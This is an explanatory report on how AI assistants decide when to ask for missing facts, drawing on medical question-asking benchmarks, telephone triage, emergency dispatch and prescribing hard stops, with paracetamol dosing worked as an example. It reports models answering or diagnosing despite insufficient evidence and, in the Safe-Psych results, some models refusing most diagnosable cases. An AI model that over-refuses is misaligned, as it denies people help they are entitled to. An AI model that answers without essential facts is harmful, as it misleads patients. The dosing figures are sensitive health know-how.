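Accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model asked for the essential facts, because models guess well without them. MediQ is a benchmark of multiple-choice medical cases in which a model starts with part of the patient's information and can ask for more. Huang and colleagues gave a 30-billion-parameter model only the partial information and didn't let it ask questions. It answered roughly 60–70% of cases correctly, compared with 86–91% when it had the full record. A model that scored 65% on MediQ might therefore have asked a few useful questions or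 none.

Gemini 3 Flash answered 67.5% of three-fact logic puzzles correctly but gathered enough information in only 40.5% of them. Each answer is either true or false, so a model that was always right when it had enough information and otherwise guessed at random would score about 70%. Most of Gemini's correct answers on the remaining puzzles could therefore be lucky guesses.

A model can also gather enough facts and still answer wrongly. On one set of mathematics problems with four missing facts, gpt-oss-120B gathered enough facts 60% of the time but gave the right answer only 32% of the time. An evaluator needs both measures to tell a model that asks badly from one that asks well and then miscalculates.

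A lucky guess of 3 mL also rightly fails on final sufficiency. But the measure only works if someone already knows which facts settle the answer. Huang and colleagues could compute it for logic, biology and mathematics, where they had the rules, but relied on final accuracy for the medical cases and Twenty Questions.

### The order of the questions

In a diagnosis, the reply to one question often determines which question is worth asking next. On their project page, Huang and colleagues give the example of a 35-year-old with arm pain. The assistant asks where the pain is worst. The patient says the hand, so the assistant asks whether the fingers change colour in the cold, then whether a finger clicks or catches as it bends. One does, which suggests trigger finger. If the pain had been worst in the forearm, the assistant would have asked about redness instead.

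Models that asked for facts in the wrong order were less accurate on these clinical pathways, even when they obtained every fact. When three facts were missing and GPT-5-mini obtained all three, it was right in 82% of the conversations where it obtained them in the pathway's order and 62% of those where it used another order. There were about 60 conversations of each kind.

The order of the questions may not have caused the whole difference in accuracy. The same three facts lead to the same diagnosis in any order, and a model that hasn't learned the pathway is likely to ask in the wrong order and misread the replies. A further test partly supports this explanation. When Huang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini all 59 decision trees to consult, its accuracy rose to 93% when it asked in the wrong order, compared with 98% in the right order. Only 15 conversations were out of order, however, and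 a larger gap remained for gpt-oss-20B, a weaker model. A designer who already has the pathway should build its order into the assistant, because this avoids irrelevant questions even if the order itself doesn't affect accuracy.

### When facts only shift the odds

A logic puzzle has a point at which the facts settle the answer. In medicine, a reply more often makes some diagnoses likelier and others less likely, so an assistant needs a way to compare questions that only narrow the field. Expected information gain is the usual measure. It is the amount by which a question should reduce entropy, the measure of uncertainty that Zhang and Choi applied to simulated replies:

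gain = H(now) − Σ P(reply) × H(after that reply)

Suppose the four swimming animals are equally likely, which gives an entropy of 2 bits. Asking whether the animal has gills has a one-in-four chance of leaving only the shark, with 0 bits of entropy, and a three-in-four chance of leaving three animals, with 1.58 bits. The average remaining entropy is 1.19 bits, so the question gains 0.81 bits. Asking whether the animal is warm-blooded always leaves two animals and 1 bit, so it gains 1 bit. That makes it the better first question, although its answer alone can never identify the animal.

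Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026), in *MedClarify*, apply this idea to diagnosis. Their system works in a loop:

1. A language model lists five candidate diagnoses and gives each a confidence score.
2. The model writes questions that could count against the leading diagnosis and favour one of its rivals, plus one question meant to uncover a condition that isn't on the list.
3. For each question, the model imagines a "yes" and a "no" and draws up a new list of diagnoses for each. The system scores the question by how much the two replies would reduce entropy, with extra credit if they would point to very different parts of medicine or keep a broad range of conditions in view.
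4. The system asks the question with the highest score and combines the reply with its earlier probabilities using Bayes' rule. It stops after ten questions, or sooner if one diagnosis is above 97% or leads the next by more than 85 percentage points.

In one case from the MedClarify paper, a 50-year-old man has had severe lower chest pain for an hour. A simpler system asked mostly about the heart and lungs and diagnosed acute coronary syndrome. MedClarify also asked about pain in the back, vomiting and alcohol, and correctly diagnosed acute pancreatitis.

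The scoring gives "yes" and "no" equal weight, however unlikely one of them is. In the animal example, it would give the question about gills a gain of 1.21 bits and wrongly rank it above the question about warm blood. It would also overrate a question about a rare but decisive symptom. The extra terms in the score may offset this in some cases, but a designer who uses the method should estimate how likely each reply is.

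Before testing the questions, Wong and colleagues measured how much each kind of information matters. They took 469 cases from three medical collections and had Llama 3.3 70B diagnose each one without asking anything, first from the full record and then with one kind of information hidden. Four kinds stood out:

| Hidden information | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Laboratory results | 19.8 |
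| Imaging | 16.6 |
| Symptoms | 7.2 |
| Physical examination | 7.1 |

The two largest falls involve facts that a person typing at home often can't supply. The simulated patient in the later tests had the whole record and could report a blood result on request, but a real patient may not have had the blood test. The figures are also averages for whole categories across many diseases, so a designer can't use them to work out which symptom to ask about.

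In the hardest test, MedClarify began with only the patient's demographics and main symptom. It was 26.9 percentage points more accurate than a model that answered at once, but only 5.7 points more accurate than one that asked questions without scoring them. Most of the benefit therefore came from asking questions at all. MedClarify also updates its probabilities in a way that the simpler system does not, so the choice of questions may explain only part of the 5.7-point difference.

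MedClarify asked roughly nine questions per case, and its simulated patients answered all of them clearly. That is far too many for a man who has had severe chest pain for an hour, because he needs an ambulance whether the cause is his heart or his pancreas. Expected information gain doesn't account for this because it measures the reduction in uncertainty, not the value of information. A question that separates two diseases with the same treatment can score well even if the answer changes nothing for the patient.

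### A procedure for choosing the facts

For a known kind of request, a designer can choose the facts before any user arrives:

1. List the candidate facts. Start from whatever determines the right answer, such as a formula, a dosing table or a guideline, and add what an experienced professional would ask. A model can suggest more, but it shouldn't be the only source, given how many facts models leave out.
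2. Vary each fact across its plausible values while keeping the others fixed, and look up the right answer each time.
3. Drop the facts that never change the answer materially.
4. Drop the facts that the user cannot know, then check whether the rest still form a sufficient set. If they don't, look for a substitute, give a branching answer or defer to a human expert.
5. Order the rest. Put first any fact that could settle the answer alone or make another question unnecessary, then the facts that narrow the answer most. If two are about equal, start with the one that is easier to supply.

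Huang and colleagues validated their logic puzzles with a check much like the second step. They kept a fact only if they could find two cases that differed in that fact alone and had different answers. Both cases had to be possible, because some combinations of facts never occur.

The answers used in the second step must come from the dosing table or an expert, not from the model. Automating the step by changing a fact in the prompt and checking whether the model's answer changes would show which facts the model uses, which may not be the facts it should use. For example, if a model always replies "6 mL", every fact will look irrelevant.

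Testing a fact with only one set of values for the others can also mislead. A designer who tried both strengths of paracetamol only for a 4 kg baby would get the same advice each time and wrongly conclude that strength doesn't matter. Designers therefore need to test each fact with several values of the others.

Here is how the main candidates fare when a parent asks how much paracetamol to give:

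| Candidate fact | Does it change the volume? | Can the parent find it out? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | Yes: by Medsafe's formula, 5 mL of the weaker liquid at 8 kg and 10 mL at 16 kg | Usually, with scales | Ask |
| Strength | Yes: 6 mL or 3 mL at 11 kg | Yes, from the label | Ask |
| Age | Not in a table that goes by weight | Yes | Keep as a substitute for weight |
| Flavour or colour | No | Yes | Drop |
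| Time of the last dose | No, but it changes when the child can have it | Usually | State the four-hour rule without asking |

The time of the last dose is a borderline case. It can change the advice from "3 mL" to "nothing yet", so it is essential if the parent means to give the medicine now. But the assistant can state the four-hour rule in one sentence instead of asking, since the parent can easily check the time against it.

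Varying the weight also shows how precise the parent's reply must be. If a parent says "about 11", the assistant doesn't need a more exact figure, but it should ask for one when the estimate could fall in either of two rows with different volumes.

Some parents have no scales to weigh their child. The assistant can't work out the dose from the medicine's strength alone, but it can use the child's age instead of the weight if the health authority in the parent's country publishes dose volumes by age. Otherwise, it should refer the parent to a pharmacist rather than estimate the weight itself.

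The assistant should ask for the child's weight before the medicine's strength, because if the weight is very low, the answer doesn't depend on the label. Weight also narrows the answer more. If Pharmac's seventeen weight rows were equally likely, learning which row applies would remove about 4.1 bits of uncertainty, while learning which of two equally likely bottles the parent has would remove 1. These figures don't measure danger, since confusing the bottles doubles or halves the dose, while being one row out changes it much less.

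The assistant has only two facts to collect, so it may as well ask for both in one message. Spreading questions over several turns helped models that were still working out what they needed, but here the designer has already worked that out. If the assistant asked separately, parents of very small babies would not have to check the label, but everyone else would need an extra round of conversation.

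## Required questions in telephone triage, emergency dispatch and prescribing

A child's weight and the strength of the medicine determine how much paracetamol to give, but not whether the child needs something else first. Researchers in the Netherlands had trained callers ring out-of-hours medical centres with a question that a parent might also type to an assistant. The callers said that a five-year-old had just vomited and asked whether to give him the paracetamol they had in the house. In 51 of the calls, the boy had also fallen that afternoon and had a swelling on the back of his head, so a clinician needed to see him that evening. The callers mentioned the fall only if asked about a head injury, and they got the right advice in one of the 51 calls.

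Health services require staff, or the software they use, to collect certain facts before acting. These rules have failed when call handlers skipped questions that would have changed their advice, and when dispatchers kept asking questions while someone's heart had stopped.

### The steps of a triage call

Telephone triage means working out by phone how urgent a problem is and what care it needs. Derkx, Rethans and colleagues (2008), in *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling at Dutch out of hours centres*, who ran the test with the vomiting child, divide it into gathering information and then deciding what to do. In more detail, a full protocol has six steps:

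1. Establish who is calling, who the patient is and what the complaint is. The complaint determines which list of questions comes next.
2. Ask about red flags, which are symptoms or signs that call for urgent care whatever else is true. Ambulance services in England do this before they even take the address.
3. Ask the obligatory questions for that complaint. The Dutch list for an adult with a nosebleed has ten, including how much blood the person has lost, whether they have bruises and whether they take blood thinners.
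4. Assign an urgency. The Dutch centres could have the patient seen within one to two hours, within two to six hours, or by a general practitioner the next day, or could advise self-care.
5. Give home advice if nobody needs to see the patient, such as which painkiller to take and how much.
6. Say what should prompt the caller to ring back. Clinicians call this safety-net advice, and it gives the patient some protection if the earlier steps went wrong.

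In many countries, the lists of required questions are built into software. *Compliance with telephone triage advice among adults aged 45 years and older* (Tran, Gibson and colleagues, 2017) describes an Australian helpline whose nurses follow about 400 computerised guidelines and end each call with one of a fixed set of outcomes, from transfer to an ambulance service down to self-care. When nurses told patients to go to an emergency department immediately, about 69% went to one, or to a hospital, within 24 hours. Patients who had already intended to go were more likely to comply. If an assistant asks the right questions and its advice then contradicts the person's plan, it should therefore explain which answer changed the advice.

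### Right answers from too few questions

Derkx and colleagues had their callers present each of seven cases three times to each of 17 centres, for 357 calls in total. None of the centres noticed that the calls were simulated. A panel of general practitioners had agreed on nine to 15 obligatory questions for each case. Six of the cases formed three pairs, and the two cases in each pair differed only in one reply, which changed the urgency.

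| Caller's problem | Fact that emerged only if the call handler asked | Right advice | Obligatory questions asked | Calls with the right advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child with fever | None | Self-care | 30% | 100% |
| Adult with nosebleed | None | Self-care | 19% | 96% |
| Adult with nosebleed | Several new bruises | Be seen that evening | 21% | 2% |
| Adult with fever | None | Self-care | 16% | 94% |
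| Adult with fever | Irregular use of malaria tablets | Be seen that evening | 17% | 22% |
| Child with vomiting | None | Self-care | 24% | 96% |
| Child with vomiting | Head injury a few hours earlier | Be seen that evening | 19% | 2% |

Call handlers asked 21% of the obligatory questions on average, or two to three per call. They chose the right urgency in 58% of calls, too low an urgency (under-triage) in 41% and too high an urgency in 1%.

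A score of 58% is barely better than the 57% a call handler would have got by recommending self-care to everyone, which was the right advice in four of the seven cases. Derkx and colleagues call even the correct self-care advice an educated guess, because the call handlers hadn't asked enough to know that the patient's nosebleed was harmless. When they made the same guess about the patient with the bruises, they were nearly always wrong.

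Only 54% of the questions the call handlers asked were on the obligatory list. With nosebleeds, they often asked about allergies or high blood pressure, which might explain the bleeding but don't affect how urgent it is. Asking the right question also didn't guarantee the right advice. One call handler heard about the bruises, said there might be something wrong with the caller's blood, and suggested seeing a doctor the following week.

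Asking more questions may not be enough to get the advice right. Staff at one centre asked 42% of the obligatory questions, twice the average, but gave the right advice in only 52% of calls. With 21 calls per centre, this could easily be chance. It is also roughly what we would expect if one question out of about ten decides the case, since someone who asks four of the ten will usually miss it.

The 41% isn't an estimate of how often real callers are under-triaged, because Derkx and colleagues built the pairs so that one easily missed fact would matter. Some of their panel thought the combination of a nosebleed and bruises was quite uncommon. The researchers also left out emergencies, which call handlers are known to recognise much better.

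### When the complaint selects the wrong list

Software can fix the most obvious Dutch failing because it can ask all ten questions every time, but the questions will come from whichever list the first step selected. In *Patient safety in remote primary care encounters*, Payne, Clarke and colleagues (2023) analysed 95 safety incidents in British primary care, nearly all involving telephone calls. They changed ages, sexes and clinical details in the published cases.

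In one case, a woman 28 weeks into her first pregnancy rang NHS 111, the health service's advice line, about urinary incontinence. The call handler accepted her description and worked through the questions for urinary problems, but her waters had broken early. By the time she arrived at a maternity department, she was in active labour and staff had lost the chance to give steroids early to help the baby. She could have answered every question on the urinary list truthfully without anyone discovering the mistake.

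A clinician also dealt with her case, but this didn't help because the clinician accepted the history that the call handler passed on. Deferring to a human expert is a weaker safeguard if the expert receives only the assistant's label for the problem. Passing on the person's own words ("I keep leaking fluid") at least gives the expert a chance to see another explanation.

In another case, a 73-year-old woman with diabetes complained of throat pain and fatigue. Staff took "throat" literally and diagnosed a viral illness, and she died of a heart attack some days later. A man with chronic lung disease rang because his breathlessness was getting worse. Staff asked whether it was an emergency, and he said no. They booked an appointment for two weeks later, but he died before it took place.

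That last question asked the patient to decide whether his breathlessness was an emergency, which he could not judge. He could have said whether he was able to walk across the room. Required questions should cover things that people can observe and leave the inference to whoever applies the protocol. They should also check that the complaint leads to the right list of questions before that list is used. If a woman reports leaking urine, for example, asking whether she is pregnant can show that the urinary list is the wrong one.

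Staff in Payne and colleagues' study often caught what a list of questions would have missed. A man with high blood pressure and diabetes phoned to ask for painkillers for his sinuses. He had also been vomiting, his story didn't quite make sense, and he sounded unwell, so a trainee doctor insisted on seeing him, and he turned out to be having a heart attack. Several services had turned such experience into rules of thumb, such as seeing any child whose parent rings back, or marking a case as urgent if in doubt and letting the duty doctor decide.

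These incidents show how a question list can go wrong, but not how often. Payne and colleagues searched several years of complaints, claims and reports and found fewer than 100 incidents. They could not establish that the phone call caused the harm.

### Two questions before resuscitation

An emergency dispatcher doesn't have time to ask ten questions during a cardiac arrest. Survival falls by 7–10% for each minute without cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), according to *Experiences, challenges, and best practices of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Imbriaco, Galazzi and colleagues, 2025), a review of 58 studies. Someone at the scene can start chest compressions if the dispatcher explains how, but the dispatcher must first recognise the arrest.

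Emergency dispatchers usually ask two scripted questions, whether the patient is conscious and whether they are breathing normally. If the answer to both is no, the American Heart Association's *Public Safety Answering Point Recommendations* tell the dispatcher to start CPR instructions "without delay". The association's *Telecommunicator CPR Recommendations and Performance Measures* add that a "no" to either question should be enough to send the highest-priority response, so the ambulance is on its way while the dispatcher is still asking questions. The targets are to recognise the cardiac arrest within 90 seconds of receiving the call and to start compressions within 150 seconds.

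There should be a reason for asking even the second question. Orpet, Riesenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing bystander CPR*, worked out what would happen if dispatchers in King County, Washington, asked only about consciousness. They reviewed 679 calls in which the dispatcher had established that the patient was unconscious and nobody had yet started CPR. Of these patients, 135 were in cardiac arrest.

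| | Two questions | Consciousness only |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests that the dispatcher would recognise, out of 135 | 121 | 135 |
| Other patients wrongly treated as arrests, out of 544 | 164 | 544 |
| Median extra time for the breathing question | 14 seconds | None |

Orpet and colleagues concluded that dropping the breathing question may not be worth the extra false alarms, but the choice is closer than the table suggests. About half of the patients whom dispatchers wrongly took to be in arrest received compressions, and the American Heart Association puts the injury rate in such cases at one in 50, with all the injuries to the chest wall. At those rates, the 380 extra false alarms would cause about four injuries, compared with 14 more recognised arrests and a slightly faster start for the rest. Orpet and colleagues point out that even rare injuries would add up across many countries, but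 so would the lives saved. The exercise is a good model for a designer because it measures how one question affects response time, missed cases and false alarms.

Frightened callers also find breathing hard to judge, since people in cardiac arrest may gasp. *Outline and validation of a new dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation educational bundle* cites studies in which dispatchers recognised from 46% to 98% of arrests.

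### A gate that held back the ambulance

Software can force dispatchers to ask too many questions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *LAFD dispatchers waste time getting 911 callers to start CPR* (2012), Los Angeles Fire Department dispatchers had to enter an answer to each scripted question before the program would let them continue. In one call, a dispatcher asked five times whether a man was breathing, although the caller had already said he was taking short breaths, turning pale and getting cold. When the caller asked whether paramedics were coming, the dispatcher replied that "we're going to have to wait until that happens", meaning until the questions were done.

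An internal review of 166 cardiac arrest calls found that callers began compressions in only 31% of them, after an average of 4 minutes and 12 seconds. Irreversible brain damage can begin after four minutes. A dispatcher who trained new colleagues told the newspaper that many of the questions "really don't get us anywhere". The department's medical director agreed that some had to be removed, but needed more data to persuade the vendor to change its software.

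In December 2014 the department switched to its own script. Sanko, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Emergency Medical Dispatch Systems for Performance of Telecommunicator-Assisted Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, compared 597 cardiac arrest calls from a three-month period before the change and a three-month period after it.

| | Old script | New script |
|---|---|---|
| **Callers with good English** | | |
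| Average time to recognise the arrest | 107 s | 73 s |
| Average time to first compression | 224 s | 175 s |
| Calls in which the dispatcher coached compressions | 50% | 60% |
| **Callers with limited English** | | |
| Average time to recognise the arrest | 170 s | 100 s |
| Average time to first compression | 278 s | 224 s |
| Calls in which the dispatcher coached compressions | 27% | 63% |

Besides asking fewer questions, dispatchers using the new script stopped asking for things the caller had already told them, assured callers early that help was coming, and treated a vague answer about breathing as a sign of abnormal breathing. Under that last rule, the man with the short breaths would have needed one question instead of five. Sanko and colleagues can't say which change had the largest effect, and the department was under public scrutiny at the time, which may have improved everyone's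 performance. The group with limited English was also small (61 calls), and about one patient in nine survived under either script.

British advice to bystanders has changed similarly. Under the Resuscitation Council UK's *Adult basic life support guidelines* (2025), anyone who finds an unresponsive person should ring 999 at once and check the person's breathing while waiting for an answer. If in any doubt, they should assume a cardiac arrest and start CPR. Previously, rescuers had to confirm that the breathing was abnormal before calling.

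Question lists tend to get longer again after they are cut, usually for good reasons. During the pandemic, for example, dispatchers had cause to ask about COVID-19 symptoms. *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest during the COVID-19 Pandemic* warns that these questions could delay compressions for every patient in arrest, and advises starting compressions first if infection is common enough to be worth asking about.

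### What a shorter script cannot fix

Even a very short script can get in the way. England's ambulance services start each call with three quick questions, asking whether the patient is breathing, whether they are awake and whether their breathing is noisy. Kirby, Voss and colleagues (2024), in *A conversation analytical study of call openings in Emergency Medical Service calls*, examined 38 calls about patients who were alive at the start but later went into cardiac arrest. In half of the calls, the caller tried to explain why they were ringing while the call-taker was trying to get through the questions.

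Call-takers missed information as a result. When asked whether a woman was breathing normally, one caller said "yes, well" and began explaining that she had been in bed ill all week and had just fallen off the toilet. The call-taker took the "yes", cut in with the next question and might never have come back to her breathing. Kirby and colleagues chose some of their calls because the triage may have been poor, so the figure of half is not a national rate, but the example shows how someone who wants a yes or a no can miss a much more useful answer.

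Much of the delay also comes after the questions, and cutting questions would not shorten that part. Farquharson, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *What factors delay initiation of bystander CPR in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest?*, timed 200 Scottish calls in which the dispatcher gave CPR instructions. Getting the location and contact details took a median of 36 seconds. The first compression came 151 seconds after the dispatcher identified the arrest, as callers struggled to move a heavy patient, panicked or feared doing harm.

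It is also unclear how many lives the time targets save. *Evaluation of telephone-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation recommendations for out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, which covers 2,574 arrests, reports adjusted odds ratios for survival of 1.01 for the recognition target and 0.99 for the compression target, where 1 means no difference. Ambulance arrival within eight minutes was associated with better survival. The case for asking little before CPR therefore rests more on the well-established harm of delay than on proof that a shorter script by itself saves lives.

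### Hard stops in prescribing

Hospital prescribing software can block an order until the prescriber meets a condition, which designers call a hard stop. In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe a randomised trial that they and colleagues ran with 1,971 doctors and nurse practitioners in Philadelphia. The trial targeted prescriptions that combined warfarin, a blood thinner, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take the two together are much more likely to bleed.

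When a clinician in the intervention group ordered one drug for a patient already on the other, a window appeared with a message that the system could not process the order. To proceed, the clinician had to either phone the pharmacy or state in the window that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk, which was the hospital's existing practice.

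The block made clinicians more likely to give up the order. They did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57% of the alerts, compared with 13.5% of the equivalent occasions in the control group. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined.

Four patients got their treatment late or not at all. One waited three days for the antibiotic, a critically ill patient didn't get it as a preventive treatment, and two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. Penn Medicine, the health system involved, reported that none of them was harmed, but the ethics board stopped the trial after about six months. The board had initially questioned whether it was ethical to withhold the alert from the control group, because it was so sure that the alert would help.

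The trial included nearly 2,000 clinicians, but the alerts involved only 52 patients, and four of them, about one in 13, had a delay. The trial measured orders, not bleeding. Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that it cannot show whether the block prevented more harm than it caused.

The alert message made an exception for patients who urgently needed the antibiotic, but clinicians ordering warfarin were told to stop the antibiotic first, and two of the four treatment delays involved warfarin. Clinicians could override the alert by typing a reason only if the antibiotic was for preventive use, and they did so for only seven alerts. One of the four patients still missed preventive treatment with the antibiotic, which shows that an override can be on the screen and go unused in a case it was meant for.

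### Rules for an assistant's gate

Urgent advice should come before any question, because the answers could not change it. An assistant that needs to know a child's weight and the strength of her medicine could give the urgent advice in one sentence and then ask: "If she is hard to wake, is struggling to breathe or has hit her head, get medical help now. Otherwise, what does she weigh, and what strength is on the label?"

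If the first message contains a red flag, the assistant should skip the required questions. When someone asks about aspirin and says their father has collapsed and won't wake up, the assistant should tell them to ring the emergency number. Further questions from the assistant would only distract them from the dispatcher's.

Repeated warnings lose their effect. Strom and Schinnar note that clinicians ignore most pop-up alerts, and a parent who sees the same warning above every reply will learn to skip it. Warnings should be short and specific to the request, and a question about a birthday poem doesn't need one.

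The number of questions should depend on how much harm a delay could do. A caller with a nosebleed can spare two minutes for ten questions, and the Dutch results suggest that skipping them is dangerous, but a caller beside an unconscious person can spare perhaps 14 seconds. A designer can use conversation logs to measure how long people take to answer each question and how often the reply changes the advice, as Orpet and colleagues did with recordings. A question that almost never changes the advice should be dropped unless the rare exception is grave, which would mean keeping the question about bruises and dropping the one about allergies.

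Designers also have to decide beforehand how the assistant should treat a vague reply. If a caller says "I'm not sure" during a suspected cardiac arrest, the assistant should advise chest compressions, because unnecessary compressions do far less harm than withholding needed ones. If the user is unsure of a fact needed to work out a dose of medicine, the assistant should usually not recommend a dose. When a parent can't read the label, repeating the question won't help, so the assistant should suggest asking a pharmacist.

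Every gate needs an override that leads to a useful next step. For a dose, a button marked "answer anyway" would only let the assistant guess. But if the parent has a hospital letter that prescribes 150 mg, a doctor has already chosen the dose, and the assistant needs only the strength of the bottle, not the child's weight. An assistant that still insisted on the weight would repeat the Philadelphia mistake of blocking someone with a good reason. Designers won't think of all such cases in advance. The Philadelphia researchers found such cases by checking every month for patients whom the alert had harmed or delayed, and an operator could review blocked conversations in the same way.

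### Where the comparison with an assistant breaks down

Triage staff have training that lets them depart from the script. Orpet and colleagues' dispatchers had 32 hours of initial medical training, including six on cardiac arrest, and another eight hours each year. The trainee who distrusted the sinus pain was a doctor. A language model may contain far more medical knowledge than a dispatcher has, but an operator can't assume that it will detect when a story doesn't fit. An assistant therefore needs more of the exceptions to its script written down, and it should readily refer people to someone who can examine them.

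A dispatcher on a live call can also hear gasping, panic or a long pause before "yes", and can ask again within a second. An assistant that works by text can't hear these signs, and the person may reply an hour later or never. An advantage of text is that people can write their whole account without interruption. An assistant that reads the account properly and asks only for what is missing avoids the problem that Kirby and colleagues found.

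The larger difference is that a dispatcher can send help on incomplete information. Mohammadi, Khani Jeihooni and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the challenges to telephone triage in pre-hospital emergency care*, interviewed 18 dispatchers in southern Iran. One described callers, often very young or old, who say only that the patient isn't well and then hang up. The ambulance crew still goes, and finds a cardiac arrest. Most AI assistants can't send an ambulance and don't know the user's address, so a user who leaves without answering a question has only the advice the assistant gave before asking it.

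Triage services owe their callers a duty of care and employ people to check that they meet it. The American Heart Association regards CPR instructions by phone as a standard of care, thinks dispatch centres are more likely to face liability for withholding them than for giving them, and wants a supervisor to review every call in which crews attempted resuscitation. Payne and colleagues could study their incidents because patients and relatives had complained, sued or prompted an investigation. When someone abandons a chat because an AI assistant asked for a fact they didn't have, there is usually no complaint or case file, so the operator will find out only by looking for such cases.

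## Getting a model to ask when it should, and only then

By default, a language model nearly always answers at once, even when it can detect that a request is ambiguous. It usually has no script requiring it to ask for missing facts, unlike an emergency dispatcher, whose script requires asking whether the patient is breathing.

Su and Cardie measured this gap in May 2026. They took 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of real Google searches that annotators had sorted into ambiguous (575 of the 1,000) and clear (425). "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous, for example, because different actresses played the part in 1982, 1999 and 2014. They tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in three settings:

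1. The model answered each question, and the researchers scored the answer.
2. The model judged whether each question was ambiguous, without having to answer it.
3. A second model read the replies and recorded whether each one contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

When told to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most of the models recognised roughly 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When they had to answer the same questions, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made their answers more accurate, but they asked even less often. If dosing tables have the same effect, an assistant that can look up Pharmac's table may be even less likely to ask which bottle the parent has.

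The gap is probably smaller than those figures suggest, for two reasons. The models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent skill at spotting ambiguity came from a tendency to say "ambiguous". GPT-4 had the opposite bias, recognising about 90% of the clear questions but at most 27% of the ambiguous ones. Also, a reply that named the actress in all three versions of *Annie* would count as an answer, although it is a good branching answer. Neither reason explains why models that could spot most ambiguous questions asked about almost none of them.

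### Why training favours an immediate answer

Developers usually train a chatbot partly on human preferences, by having annotators compare possible replies to a message and training the model to produce the kind they prefer. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024), Herlihy, Neville and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of Maryland suggested that this method teaches models not to ask. They explain that annotators typically judge a single reply. The benefit of a clarifying question appears only in the next reply, which the annotator never sees, so the question looks less helpful than a complete answer.

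The annotator also isn't the person who asked. An annotator comparing "Give 6 mL" with "What strength is on the label?" doesn't have the bottle, so they can't find out that 6 mL is wrong. Annotators may have different preferences from users too, such as preferring longer replies.

Herlihy and colleagues used a language model to classify 600 messages that people had sent to OpenAssistant, an open chatbot project. More than 23% were hard to answer well because they left out a fact. The researchers then gave messages like these to GPT-4, the leading model at the time. It asked or hedged somewhat more often when more information was missing, but its most common response was still to answer directly, however much was missing.

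That pattern fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. Su and Cardie also blame rewards for the behaviour they found, but they didn't test this either. Other researchers have since run the proper test, which is to change the preferences and see whether the model asks more.

### What a cautious prompt can do

The easiest remedy is an instruction in the prompt. Herlihy and colleagues found that a prompt encouraging clarification improved product and film recommendations for simulated users whose requests left out a lot of detail. The benefit shrank as the requests became more complete, which is what a designer would want.

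Medical diagnosis is a harder test. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) introduces Safe-Psych, a benchmark built from 1,048 anonymised notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania. Each note has up to five sections: the symptoms on arrival, the psychiatric history, the psychiatrist's examination, the psychologist's tests and any other relevant illnesses. The model can receive these sections one at a time.

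Two psychiatrists read every note and decided whether it supported a diagnosis and, if so, which section first made one possible. A third settled disagreements about the diagnosis or whether the note supported one. The right action is to clarify before that section and to diagnose from then on. If the note never supports a diagnosis, the right action at the end is to abstain, since there is nothing more to ask for.

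The researchers tested nine models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In one condition, the model saw the whole note and the prompt told it to abstain if the evidence was insufficient. Most of the models still diagnosed more than 60% of the cases that the psychiatrists had judged insufficient. Presacan and colleagues ran four of the models five times each, with these average results:

| Model | Diagnosed when the evidence was insufficient | Abstained when the evidence was sufficient | How much more often it abstained when it should |
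|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 14% | 15 points |
| Qwen-3-32B | 69% | 21% | 10 points |
| Med42-v2-8B, a medical model | 92% | 5% | 4 points |
| Mistral-3.1-24B | 24% | 58% | 18 points |

Mistral was much more cautious than GPT-5.4 but only slightly better at telling which cases called for caution. It looks far safer in the first column, but it also refused to diagnose most of the patients it could have diagnosed. The last column compares how often each model abstained on the two kinds of case, and the two models are close on that measure. These differences are rough, because both psychiatrists judged the evidence insufficient in only 9% of cases.

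When the models received the notes one section at a time, a neutral prompt asked for a diagnosis and mentioned that more information might follow. Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral asked for more information at the first stage in over half of the cases where the psychiatrists would have waited. GPT-5.4 did so in about a quarter, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Med42 in fewer than a tenth. Some of the failures to ask came from following the prompt, which requested a diagnosis.

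A more cautious prompt included an instruction to request specific missing information if it could change the diagnosis. Premature diagnoses fell substantially and more diagnoses came at the right stage, but many patients who could have been diagnosed never were. Caution had a potential benefit, because premature diagnoses were less accurate than timely ones. Extra reasoning didn't remove the trade-off. With reasoning allowances of 0, 128 and 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text), Gemini diagnosed 24%, 19% and 23% of the cases with insufficient information. Its rate of needless abstention stayed high, at about 71% with the largest allowance.

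Safe-Psych can't show whether the models asked good questions, because any specific request returned the next section of the note, whatever the model had asked for. It does show the limits of a general instruction to be careful, which makes a model less ready to commit to an answer but doesn't specify which facts matter.

For a known kind of request, the designer can specify which facts the model needs. A prompt for the paracetamol assistant should list the child's weight and the strength on the label, and tell the model to answer immediately if the parent has given both. A stricter design uses ordinary code to decide whether the assistant can answer. The model copies the weight and the strength from the conversation into two fields, and the program withholds the dose until both are full. The model could still misread a message, but it could no longer treat the strength as optional.

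Either design needs testing on pairs of requests that differ only in whether an essential fact is present. If a new prompt makes the model ask more often about both versions, it hasn't made the model better at detecting when a fact is missing.

### Training on what happens after the question

If judging one reply at a time discourages questions, the obvious repair is to judge the reply that comes after the question. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, build preferences this way:

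1. Take a question to which annotators have given several different right answers. Each answer stands for one user, who had that meaning in mind.
2. Have models write several candidate replies, including direct answers and clarifying questions.
3. For each clarifying question, simulate what each user would say, and let the model answer again with that information.
4. Score every candidate by the share of users who end up with the answer they expected.
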